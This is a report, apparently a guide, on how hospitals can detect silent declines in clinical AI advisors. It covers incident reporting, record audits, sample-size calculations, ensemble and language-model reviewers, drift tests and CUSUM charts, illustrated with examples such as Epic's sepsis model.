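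| Events the hospital investigates (17 of 48) | 6 |
| Events that lead to a change (11 of 48) | 4 |

Eighteen reports about one advisor would be alarming if someone saw them together, but nobody would, because staff file them under different categories and different committees review them. For example, staff record bleeding after too high a dose as a medication error, late antibiotics as a delay in treatment, and a fall after a sedative simply as a fall. Any changes that followed might well be extra training for the clinicians involved, which would leave the advisor as it was.

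The hospital also received reports before the advisor began to fail. Its usual 4,000 wrong decisions a year would cause 400 harm events, and about 141 of those would reach its systems. The failure raises the 141 to about 159. The yearly number has a standard deviation of about √141, or 12, so chance alone would produce a total that high in about 7% of normal years. If the reports are split evenly among four headings, the number under each rises from about 35 to 40 a year, which nobody would notice.

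Sorting the reports by whether they mention the advisor helps only if staff mention it often. If one in ten reports mentions it, the number of those reports rises from about 14 to 16 a year. The hospital would learn that its advisor is sometimes involved in harm, but not that it had got worse.

### Search the records for signs of harm

A hospital can look for harm without waiting for reports by using a trigger tool, a list of signs in patient records that often accompany harm. For example, an order for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, may mean that a patient had too much morphine. A reviewer who finds a trigger reads the rest of the record to see whether care caused harm.

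The 299 harm events in the inspector general's study came from a search of this kind. According to ICD10monitor's *The OIG Report That Might Go Unnoticed or Simply be Ignored*, nurses screened the records with the Global Trigger Tool, a list from the nonprofit Institute for Healthcare Improvement, and six physicians then examined the cases the nurses selected. Hospitals later answered questions about 266 of the events, and just over a third of those were certain to be in the hospitals' own systems. This comparison favours the search because it includes only events that the search found, and the number it missed is unknown.

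Trigger tools find harm from every cause. HHS OIG notes that better care could have prevented only 43% of the events in the study, so many triggers will flag cases in which nobody made a mistake. To find harm linked to an advisor, a hospital should match the triggers to the advisor's log. If the advisor recommends painkiller doses, the hospital could count how many patients per 1,000 recommendations need naloxone within a day, and plot the rate each month. It could also write triggers for the advisor's likely mistakes, such as a switch of antibiotic within three days of a recommendation. This works best for harm that appears soon after a recommendation, and less well for slower harm, such as that from a missed cancer.

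Even if the example hospital found every harm event from an advised decision, the signal would be modest. The yearly total would rise from 400 to 450, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of 20. The rise in wrong decisions is about eight times its standard deviation. A hospital that counts only harm therefore discards most of the evidence, because harm is rarer than error.

### Make the advisor easy to report

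Some hospitals have added a question about AI to their incident forms. Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, an American hospital group, calls his organisation's version "a weak solution" because staff may see a problem without connecting it to the AI underneath (*Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting*, Healthcare Innovation, 2026). Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag. It has also opened an inbox for problems that are not about safety, and clinical reviewers who understand AI help examine the reports.

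A form can avoid some of this difficulty if the software fills in what the reporter may not know:

| Item on the form | Who fills it in | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Did software recommend, warn, rank or draft anything relevant? Yes, no or don't know | The reporter | She may not know which tools count as AI |
| Every advisor that produced something for this patient during the stay | The software | She can tick a name she would not have remembered |
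| The advice, the time, the model version and the full prompt | The software | A model may answer differently when someone tries again |
| Was the advice wrong, missing, late or confusing? | The reporter | These faults have different causes |
| What did the clinician do, and did the error reach the patient? | The reporter | Near misses belong here as well |

The reporter answers three short questions, and "don't know" is an acceptable answer to the first. The list of advisors is probably the most valuable item, because it lets the hospital find every report in which a given advisor played a part, whatever heading the report is under. An advisor's presence in a report doesn't prove that it caused anything, since a heavily used advisor will appear in many reports by coincidence. The form should also have room for a description in plain words. The Patient Safety Authority asks reporters to write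 "AI" or "artificial intelligence", name the software and describe the full context, so that its analysts can find the report.

Near misses need a quicker reporting method, because a doctor who has just rejected bad advice has little reason to fill in a form. The advisor's screen could have a "this looks wrong" button that saves the advice with one click. In the example hospital, clinicians normally reject about 8,000 pieces of wrong advice a year. If they flagged one in 20, the hospital would receive 400 flags a year, far more than the number of harm reports.

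When decisions get worse, the number of flags can rise or fall, depending on the cause. If the share of advice that is wrong grows from 10% to 12.8%, clinicians will reject more wrong advice, and flags will rise from 400 to about 510 a year. The hospital could detect that in three or four months. But if clinicians start to catch 75% of the wrong advice instead of 80%, flags will fall to 375 a year. Decisions get worse by about the same amount in both cases, but in the second the advisor appears to have improved.

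Both calculations assume that clinicians keep flagging one in 20 of the errors they catch. In practice, they may press the button often in the first month and then forget about it, especially if nobody replies. The hospital should therefore treat flags mainly as examples to read. A sudden cluster of flags about one drug deserves attention even if the total is falling.

### Pool reports from many hospitals

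A hospital that receives two puzzling reports a year about an advisor can't do much with them. If 50 hospitals use the same advisor, someone who saw all 100 reports might find a pattern. ECRI has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical technology since 1972. In August 2026, it extended the network to errors by AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

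Clinicians and hospitals can send ECRI any suspected AI error, including one that somebody caught before it reached a patient. ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a danger, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Unlike MAUDE, ECRI's network doesn't require the tool to be a medical device, so it can take reports about a chat-style advisor or software that drafts a doctor's notes.

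The network is too new to have shown what it can find. Reports are voluntary, and ECRI will not know how many decisions each advisor contributed to, so it can't calculate error rates. Pooling reports makes them more useful, but hospitals won't report an advisor's error if they mistake it for an ordinary complication.

### Listen to what staff say about the advisor

Staff don't report much of what they know about a tool's failures. Nurses may agree among themselves that its summaries are unreliable and check them by hand, but not report the errors they correct because fixing them seems like part of the job. A manager could find this out by asking a few people on each ward every month what they have started to double-check and which advice they no longer read.

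*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) gives an idea of what such conversations reveal. Wells and Park wrote the report for the AI Now Institute, an advocacy organisation critical of the AI industry, and drew on focus groups with nurses. It opens with an invented nurse's night shift, which combines real nurses' experiences. She uses at least eight kinds of AI during the shift, and she looks for errors in AI summaries of a patient's chart and suggests corrections. A patient throws a shoe at a screen because the AI nurse on it can't understand his accent.

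Wells and Park argue that nurses often have to work with untested tools and no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. If so, a nurse who finds an error may not know whether to tell her manager, the IT department or the supplier, or whether she will be blamed. A nurse who uses eight tools in one shift may also not know which one made the error.

These accounts can't show how common the problems are, because the organisation has a position to defend and a composite character may face in one night problems that real nurses meet over months. But a hospital can use them to decide what to ask its own staff. If the example hospital learned that nurses on three wards had stopped trusting the advisor's drug summaries, it would know which summaries to examine first.

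### The failures that reports find best

Reports are most useful for problems that nobody expected. Every other check requires someone to decide beforehand what to count or which error to plant. The nurse whose pager went silent uncovered a hospital-wide failure with one report, although she was not following a plan to test pagers. Staff in Pennsylvania could describe afterwards how a new monitoring program had buried an urgent finding under notifications, so nobody had to predict the problem.

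One strange case can be enough to start an inquiry. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* describes claims to the FDA about a navigation system for sinus surgery, to which the manufacturer added AI in 2021. The claims are unconfirmed and don't show that the AI caused an injury, but an investigator can learn from them which device to examine and what to look for. The investigator couldn't learn this from a rise of 18 harm events under four headings.

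Whether staff report an event depends more on how odd it looks than on how much harm it does. If the example hospital's advisor recommended ten times the usual dose of insulin, the nurse would probably report it the same day, even if she never gave the dose. If it recommended 10% too much, a few more patients would have low blood sugar, and staff would give them something sweet to drink without reporting it.

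## Re-judge a sample of decisions

In an audit, experts re-judge a sample of ordinary past decisions. This is the most direct way to estimate how many decisions are wrong. It can also find errors that nobody noticed at the time, such as an insulin dose that was 10% too high, which hospital staff are unlikely to report. But detecting a small rise in the error rate takes thousands of cases.

### Choose the reference standard

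The hospital first has to decide what counts as the right answer. For AI that reads scans, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, prefers laboratory results on tissue or the patient's final outcome. It also accepts the radiologist's report or a later scan. The preferred results take longer to arrive and cover fewer patients. A laboratory report exists only if a doctor took a tissue sample, so an audit that relied on these reports would leave out most patients whom the AI had wrongly called healthy.

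A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was wrong. A doctor may reasonably send home a patient who has chest pain but normal tests, and the patient may then have a heart attack that night. Reviewers should therefore judge whether a decision was sound using only what the clinician could have known at the time, though they need the outcome to check whether an advisor's predictions came true.

The choice of standard can change the result more than a real failure would. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on 198,494 hospital visits and measured its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The model's AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that American hospitals use for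 quality reporting, 0.89 with the usual research definition and 0.85 with one designed for public health surveillance. A hospital that changed definitions between two audits might wrongly conclude that its model had become much worse.

The hospital also has to decide what to count as one case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the same product when each hospital stay counted once, but 0.62 when each prediction counted separately. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one when each prediction was counted. Evaluating each prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences if the software sends her every alert.

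### The audits of Epic's sepsis model

All these results concern a model from Epic Systems, which makes patient record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan reported 0.63 from their own test on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to Epic's reference standard. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and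 the US public health agency, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Of the patients with an alert, 12% had sepsis. The model caught just 183 cases in which the patient had not received antibiotics in time, which were the cases where a warning could have helped most.

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, compared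 with 7% to 14% of the old version's. According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 still used the old one, four years after the Michigan audit.

The new version still needs local checks. The threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. In Michigan, the researchers had to leave out 30% of the sepsis cases because those patients met the definition within an hour of arrival, before they had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable score. An audit should report such cases separately, since patients can come to harm when an advisor cannot give useful advice.

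The reference standard had a weakness here too. Patients counted as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and given antibiotics, so untreated sepsis counted as no sepsis. An alert could also prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small. A hospital can avoid this effect by first running an advisor in shadow mode, where clinicians do not see its advice, as Dutta's team did when testing the model.

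### Draw the sample and hide the advice

When no laboratory test or outcome can settle the matter, the hospital needs a panel of reviewers. An audit could work as follows:

1. List every advised decision in the period, including those where the advisor gave no answer, and draw cases at random.
2. Give the reviewers a copy of the record as it stood just before the decision, without the advice, the clinician's choice or anything that happened later.
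3. Ask two reviewers to write down, independently, every choice they would consider acceptable.
4. Have a third expert settle any disagreement.
5. Compare the agreed answer with the clinician's final decision and, separately, with the advice.

Reviewers should not see the advice, because it could influence them as it influenced the clinician. In the X-ray experiment, even radiologists followed wrong advice. Removing every trace of the advice from the records is hard, since a clinician may have copied part of an earlier answer from the advisor into her notes. To check, the hospital can ask reviewers to guess what the advisor recommended. If they often guess correctly when the advice was wrong, their copies of the records probably still contain traces of it.

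The separate comparisons in the last step help locate a failure. If the advice is wrong more often than before, the advisor or its patients have changed. If the advice is as good as before but final decisions are worse, staff are probably using it differently. Reviewers will approve any acceptable choice, so the audit won't reveal an advisor that tends to recommend the more expensive of two suitable drugs. That tendency is easier to find with paired cases.

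### Measure how far the reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 200 decisions. Each calls 8 of them wrong, but they choose the same case only 5 times. They agree on 194 of the 200 cases, or 97%, which looks excellent. Yet they agree on only 5 of the 11 cases that either of them called wrong. Chance alone would produce agreement on 92.3% of cases, so kappa is

(0.970 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) = 0.61.

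Reviewers' mistakes also distort the error rate. Suppose the panel in the example hospital misses 10% of wrong decisions and marks 2% of right ones as wrong. It would report an error rate of 5.5% before the advisor fails and 6.0% afterwards, when the true rates are 4.0% and 4.5%. The reported rates are too high because right decisions are so much more common that the panel wrongly rejects more of them than it misses wrong ones.

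A constant distortion would not matter much, but reviewers can become stricter or more lenient. If this panel began to mark 2.5% of correct decisions as wrong instead of 2%, the reported rate would rise by about half a percentage point, as much as it did in the real failure. To guard against this, the hospital can mix old cases with new ones, remove the dates and have the same reviewers judge them all together.

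### How many cases an audit needs

Assume now that the reviewers are always right and that the example hospital knows its normal error rate is 4.0%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4.5%, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of cases it needs is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²,

where p₀ is the normal rate and p₁ the rate after the failure. The value 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm limit and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₀ = 0.040 and p₁ = 0.045,

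n = [(0.322 + 0.174) / 0.005]² ≈ 9,900.

Most of the difficulty comes from the small difference in the denominator. To detect a rise half as large, the hospital would need about four times as many cases. If each of two reviewers spends ten minutes on a case, smaller audits compare as follows:

| Cases | Errors expected at 4.0% and 4.5% | 95% interval if the audit finds 4.0% | Chance of detecting the rise | Reviewers' time |
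|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 and 9 | 2.0% to 7.7% | 7% | 67 hours |
| 1,000 | 40 and 45 | 3.0% to 5.4% | 20% | 333 hours |
| 5,000 | 200 and 225 | 3.5% to 4.6% | 54% | 1,667 hours |
| 9,900 | 396 and 446 | 3.6% to 4.4% | 80% | 3,300 hours |

A routine audit of 200 cases is unlikely to detect this failure. The hospital would have to find at least 14 errors to rule out chance at the 5% level. It would find that many 3% of the time while the advisor was working properly and 7% of the time after it had failed. The error rate would have to more than double, to about 8.5%, for the audit to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Small audits can still find examples of errors and rule out disastrous failures, but a reassuring result doesn't show that decisions are as good as they were.

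The hospital will probably need more than 9,900 cases. If it has to estimate its normal rate from another sample, it needs about 20,000 cases from each period. With the imperfect panel described above, it needs about 17,000 cases even if it knows the panel's normal result exactly. The false-alarm limit holds only if the hospital tests the result once, at the end. If it wants to check repeatedly as cases come in, it needs a sequential test.

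The Royal College of Radiologists lets each department choose its sample sizes and recommends that they reflect the clinical risk. That is sensible, because a hospital may accept a small rise in unnecessary blood tests but not in missed strokes. The hospital should still work out beforehand how small a change its audit could detect.

### Get more from the same number of reviews

Most cases in a random sample are routine and correct, so reviewers spend much of their time confirming good decisions. The hospital can learn more by choosing extra cases from groups where errors are common. One such group is cases in which the clinician overrode the advisor. Another is cases in which the clinician accepted the advice but a second model, run on every case, gave different advice.

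Suppose the example hospital's decisions divide as follows before the failure, and reviewers judge 1,000 of them:

| Group | Decisions a year | Wrong decisions | Cases reviewed | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician overrode the advisor | 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 300 | 60 |
| Clinician accepted, second model disagreed | 5,000 | 1,500 (30%) | 200 | 60 |
| Clinician and both models agreed | 85,000 | 500 (0.6%) | 500 | 3 |

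Reviewers find 123 errors in 1,000 cases. As with the separate samples of overrides and acceptances, the hospital has to weight each group's error rate by that group's share of all decisions:

0.10 × 20% + 0.05 × 30% + 0.85 × 0.6% = 4.0%.

The standard error of this estimate is the square root of the sum, over the groups, of W² × p(1 − p) / n, where W is the group's share of all decisions, p its error rate and n the number of cases reviewed. It is 0.41 percentage points, compared with 0.62 for a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 cases to be as precise. If the failure raises the error rate in all three groups by the same proportion, the hospital needs about 4,200 cases to detect the failure when sampling by group, compared with 9,900 in a simple random sample.

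The second model provides most of this gain. If the hospital only separated overrides from acceptances, it would still need more than 7,000 cases, because half of the errors would be spread across 90,000 acceptances.

Hospitals can also oversample high-stakes decisions, such as doses of blood thinners. This gives a better estimate of the errors most likely to harm someone, though it may not make the estimate of the overall error rate more precise. Whichever decisions the hospital oversamples, every decision must have some chance of selection, and the hospital must know that chance to reweight the results.

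### Errors on which everyone agrees

A hospital can miss a failure if it skips the large group in which the clinician and both models agree, even though 500 reviews of this group yield only three errors. Suppose the advisor starts to follow an outdated guideline that the second model has also learned, and clinicians trust both models. All 500 extra errors then fall into this group. A hospital that reviewed only disagreements and assumed the rest were correct would estimate an error rate of 3.5% both before and after the failure.

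Reviewing 500 cases from this group helps only a little. The expected number of errors rises from three to six, and chance alone would produce six or more in about 8% of normal audits. Each error found also represents 170 decisions, so one doubtful judgment by a reviewer moves the estimated error rate by 0.17 percentage points. If the hospital is most worried about these errors, it should review more of these cases and accept a less precise overall estimate.

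An example protocol from the Royal College of Radiologists covers an AI that checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make the lung collapse. In the simple version, reviewers check every X-ray that the AI flagged, which again reveals false alarms but not missed cases. In the fuller version, software searches the radiologists' reports for mentions of pneumothorax and compares them with the AI's findings. Experts then examine the X-rays on which the two disagree. The guidance gives the hypothetical example of a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audits, which could prompt a closer review.

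In the fuller version, an X-ray counts as correctly negative if both the AI and the radiologist call it clear. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The AI and the radiologist both find 80, the AI alone finds 5, the radiologist alone finds 10, and both miss 5. The audit includes only the 95 cases that at least one of them found, so it puts the AI's sensitivity at 85 of 95, or 89%, when the true figure is 85%. Now suppose both start to miss 10 of the cases they used to find. The AI's true sensitivity falls to 75%, but the audit's figure is 75 of 85, or 88%. To find the missed cases, experts would have to re-read a random sample of the X-rays that both had called clear.

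The protocol does include a useful measure for shadow mode. The enhanced detection rate is the number of confirmed cases that the AI found and the radiologist missed, divided by all confirmed cases (5 of 95 in the first example). The rate is harder to interpret once the AI is in use, because radiologists who see the AI's result may change their reports to match it.

### Checks that need no reference standard

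Some checks can cover every case because they don't require anyone to establish the right answer. The simplest is to watch how often an advisor flags something. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening AI whose rate of flagging women for recall tripled to nearly 50% after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system. Staff recalibrated the AI for the new software, and the rate returned to the expected level.

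A flag rate doesn't show which individual results are doubtful. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them with the Ensemble Monitoring Model, developed at Stanford University. It monitors an AI that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Five other models, each with a different design, examine the same scan, and the system counts how many agree with the AI. The system needs only the final answer from the AI, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product whose inner workings are secret.

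The researchers tested it on 2,919 scans with an AI that the FDA had cleared:

| | AI was right | AI was wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the AI | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, accompanying 454 of the AI's 592 errors (77%). In the other 138, all five models made the same mistake. Most of these scans showed a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one.

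Flagging every disagreement would have meant a second look at 45% of the scans, so the researchers set stricter thresholds. When the AI reported a bleed, the system advised caution if two or fewer of the five models agreed. When the AI reported no bleed, the system advised caution only if none agreed. The value of these warnings depended on how common bleeds were. For scans the AI called clear, the potential gain in accuracy was 3.4% if 30% of patients had a bleed, with false alarms on 1.1% of scans. If only 5% of patients had one, the gain fell to 0.41% and false alarms rose to 1.4%. For scans on which the AI reported a bleed, the gain outweighed the false alarms at every rate tested. These gains assume that radiologists correct the errors the system points out, which the study did not test.

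*Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the performance of such a system varied with patients' sex, age and race, and that it needs labelled training data for each new use. A hospital therefore needs a reference standard to train the monitor instead of to carry out the audit. The monitor's output measures doubt, not an error rate, so it is best used to choose cases for human review.

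### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a patient's record and judge a decision much as a human reviewer would, at far lower cost. Suppose a model's review costs 50 cents and a clinician's time costs $100 an hour. A model could review all 100,000 of the example hospital's decisions for $50,000, while having two clinicians review 9,900 of them would cost $330,000.

But a strong model can still fall short of professional standards. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. So the hospital first has to compare the reviewing model's judgments with those of experts. Overall agreement is a poor measure, because a reviewer that approved every decision would agree with the experts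 96% of the time. The hospital should measure what share of wrong decisions the model catches and what share of right ones it marks as wrong. The 123 errors from the audit above could serve as a test, but in 120 of them the clinician or the second model had already disagreed with the advisor, so they may be unusually easy to catch.

Suppose the reviewing model flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of right ones. In a normal year it flags 8,000 decisions, of which only 3,200 are wrong. After the failure it flags about 8,375 a year. Because the model reviews every decision, the hospital could detect that rise in about six months without any human reviews. But an update that made the model flag 5.4% of right decisions would raise the number of flags by about the same amount. The hospital should therefore keep the model's version fixed and regularly rerun it on cases that experts have already judged.

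The greater danger is that the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the advisor. If it catches only 20% of the 500 new errors because it learned from the same outdated guideline, flags rise by about 75 a year, which is less than the ordinary chance variation. The reviewer could still agree with experts on older cases as often as before, so the earlier test would not reveal the problem.

A model may also favour work like its own. For example, a model that both drafts and reviews discharge summaries may rate its own draft above a doctor's correction. Using a reviewing model from a different company, and not telling it who wrote what, should reduce this bias. It will not remove every shared error, since both models may have been trained on the same textbooks and guidelines. Clinicians still need to judge a random sample of the decisions that the reviewing model approved, without seeing its verdict.

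## Track accuracy over time

An audit estimates how often decisions are wrong in one period. To find a silent failure, the hospital has to compare periods, ideally often enough to notice a rise in errors within weeks rather than at the next yearly audit. Some methods need labels, which means somebody has to establish the right answer for each case. Others examine only the incoming cases, which takes far less work but doesn't measure accuracy.

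### Three things that can change

The two forms of drift described earlier are changes in the cases an advisor receives and changes in the right answer to a given case. Either may change the advisor's accuracy or leave it the same.

Suppose that the example hospital's decisions are wrong for 2% of patients under 65 and 6% of older patients, and that half of the patients are in each group. The overall error rate is 4.0%. If the share of older patients grows to 62.5%, it becomes

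0.375 × 2% + 0.625 × 6% = 4.5%,

although neither the advisor nor the staff have got worse at treating anyone. If the error rate had been 4% in both groups, the same change in patients would have made no difference.

Accuracy can also fall while the cases look the same, as happens in concept drift. Suppose a new guideline changes the right treatment for one patient in 200, and neither the advisor nor the clinicians adopt it. The hospital then makes nearly 500 more wrong decisions a year.

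### Test whether the incoming cases have changed

A drift test compares a sample of earlier cases with a sample of recent ones. The hospital might take 200 X-rays from each period and calculate how far apart the two sets are on average. It then mixes all 400, splits them at random into two new sets of 200, and measures the distance again. If it repeats this 999 times and no random split produces a distance as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

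Such tests easily find large changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* describes control charts that detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays. Smaller changes are harder to find. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. Their method never detected an artificial increase in the share of male patients in samples of 500 images, though it detected an increase of 40% in samples of 4,000. Yet it detected an increase of only 5% in patients aged 18 to 35, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

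The same study includes a real change, the arrival of COVID-19. The drift test detected it after a delay, but the AUROC of an AI that looked for 14 conditions hardly changed. Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals should monitor the incoming data as well as accuracy, because they can use drift alarms to decide when to pay for new labels. That is a sensible use of a cheap test, but most alarms may not reveal a drop in accuracy.

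*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed that a drift alarm can be misleading, because it can go off when a model's answers haven't changed. An image classifier turns an X-ray into a long list of numbers, then calculates its answers from that list. The researchers altered the list in ways that left every answer the same. A drift test on the list raised an alarm in all six trials, while a test on the answers raised none. When they altered the X-rays themselves, for example with blur or noise, the test on the list raised an alarm in 97% of conditions and the test on the answers in 52%.

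Watching a classifier's outputs is not always better than watching its internal numbers. The average shift in the classifier's probabilities best predicted drops in one accuracy score, but a measure of the internal numbers best predicted drops in two others. Both classifiers had also fallen short of the researchers' minimum quality standard, so the experiment tests monitoring methods, not clinical products.

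### Two tests with stated error rates

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should treat data change and performance loss as separate hypothesis tests. The first test starts from the assumption that the data have the same distribution before and after deployment:

H₀: P₀ = P₁, against H₁: P₀ ≠ P₁.

The second concerns a performance score M, such as accuracy:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, against H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ,

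where τ is the largest fall the hospital will tolerate. For each test, the hospital decides beforehand how often it will accept a false alarm and how large a change it wants to be likely to detect. Dolin and colleagues contrast this with current monitoring, which they call manual, sporadic and reactive. They also reject the idea that a model could simply keep retraining itself on new data. It might follow random fluctuations and become less accurate without anyone noticing, and auditors would struggle to examine a model that never stays the same.

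A hospital that states the error rates and chooses τ has to acknowledge what its monitoring can't find. If the example hospital tolerated a fall in accuracy of 0.5 percentage points, its 500 extra errors would be within the limit, and a well-designed test would not flag them.

Dolin and colleagues propose a scheme in which the hospital tests performance only after it finds a significant change in the data. This order is a weakness because the hospital needs labels to detect a change in the right answers. A hospital without labels can test only the incoming cases, so it would find nothing after the new guideline and never test performance. It is safer to test performance on a fixed schedule, whatever the drift test shows. The scheme also covers only predictive models and leaves language models, with their changing prompts and variable answers, to future work.

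Few manufacturers seem to plan for any of this. Dolin and colleagues report that 9% of tools have a surveillance plan, a figure taken from a review of 692 devices cleared by the FDA. That review, *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), found that 9.0% "contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance". This is narrower than having a surveillance plan, so some of the other manufacturers may have had a less formal one.

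### From the control chart to the CUSUM

Once a hospital has labels, it can plot the error rate on a control chart, like the charts of alert counts described earlier. Suppose the example hospital labels 2% of its decisions, or about 167 a month. It expects 6.7 errors a month and sets the upper limit three standard deviations higher, at about 14. The failure raises the expected number of errors to 7.5, so only about 1% of months will exceed the limit. If the hospital labels every decision, about a quarter of months will exceed the recalculated limit, so detection takes about four months on average.

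The chart is slow because it uses each month's errors separately. One month with slightly too many errors is weak evidence that accuracy has fallen, but several in a row are good evidence. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total of this evidence. Hospitals often use it to monitor surgeons, according to *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart for visualisation*.

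Each decision changes the total by the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of that result if the error rate is 4.5%, divided by its probability if the rate is 4.0%. For the example hospital,

- a wrong decision adds ln(0.045 / 0.040) = 0.11778
- a right decision adds ln(0.955 / 0.960) = −0.005222.

One wrong decision therefore outweighs about 22 right ones, and the total tends to rise when more than about 4.24% of decisions are wrong. The hospital resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Otherwise, a long run of good results would push the total far down, and later errors would have to cancel that drop before anyone noticed a failure. *Debate*, a paper on monitoring surgeons, gives the same reason. The hospital investigates when the total reaches a threshold, here 4.5.

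### How soon the example hospital would know

After the failure, the average change in the total per decision is

0.045 × 0.11778 − 0.955 × 0.005222 = 0.000313.

Dividing 4.5 by this gives about 14,400 decisions. That is too many, because it ignores the help the total gets from never falling below zero. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) uses the same reasoning to set an upper limit on the average delay. A closer approximation is

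decisions to detection ≈ (4.5 + e^−4.5 − 1) / 0.000313 ≈ 11,200.

While the advisor works properly, the total falls by an average of 0.000302 per decision when it is above zero, and

decisions between false alarms ≈ (e^4.5 − 4.5 − 1) / 0.000302 ≈ 280,000.

The time this takes depends on how many decisions the hospital labels:

| Decisions labelled | Threshold | Time to detection | Extra wrong decisions by then | Time between false alarms |
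|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 | 41 days | 56 | 2.8 years |
| 20% | 4.5 | 7 months | 280 | 14 years |
| 2% | 4.5 | 5.6 years | 2,800 | 140 years |
| 2% | 2.2 | 2.1 years | 1,050 | 10 years |

The threshold in the third row is too high. A hospital doesn't need to limit itself to one false alarm in 140 years, and lowering the threshold to 2.2 would let it find the failure more than three years sooner, though detection would still take two years, which is a long time. A hospital that labelled 2% of decisions would detect a worse failure, such as the error rate doubling to 8%, in under six months, even with a threshold of 4.5.

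These figures are averages, and some failures would take much longer to detect. They also assume that errors are independent, that reviewers are always right and that the hospital knows its normal error rate exactly. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) addresses the last assumption. Even an audit of 9,600 cases leaves a standard error of 0.2 percentage points in the estimated normal rate. If the true normal rate is 4.2% rather than 4.0%, false alarms come about every 45,000 decisions instead of every 280,000. If the true normal rate is 3.8% and the error rate rises to 4.3%, detection takes about 24,000 decisions instead of 11,200.

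### Run more than one chart

The hospital can detect a failure sooner by charting the advice separately from the final decisions. Suppose the failure occurred because the share of wrong advice grew from 10% to 12.8%. The change in final decisions would be much smaller, because clinicians catch most of the wrong advice. A CUSUM designed to detect the change in advice would need only about 900 labelled cases, or five to six months if the hospital labels 2% of cases, and would give a false alarm less than once in ten years. Audit reviewers already judge both the advice and the decision, so the second chart takes almost no extra work. The hospital still needs the chart of final decisions, because the advice chart would stay flat if the advice were as good as ever but staff had stopped checking it.

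Separate charts for groups of patients can help even more. Suppose all 500 extra errors affect one tenth of the patients, whose error rate rises from 4% to 9%. A chart for that group would need about 160 labelled cases to detect the rise. With 2% of decisions labelled, that takes about ten months, compared with more than five years for the chart of the whole hospital. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance, and each new chart adds its own false alarms.

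A hospital can also adjust the scores for how difficult each case is. Risk-adjusted CUSUMs do this in surgery, so that a surgeon does not set off the alarm just by taking on very ill patients. In the example hospital, a wrong decision would add 0.097 for a kind of case with a 20% chance of error, as estimated from past audits, and 0.122 for a kind with a 1% chance. A right decision would subtract 0.026 for the difficult case and 0.001 for the easy one.

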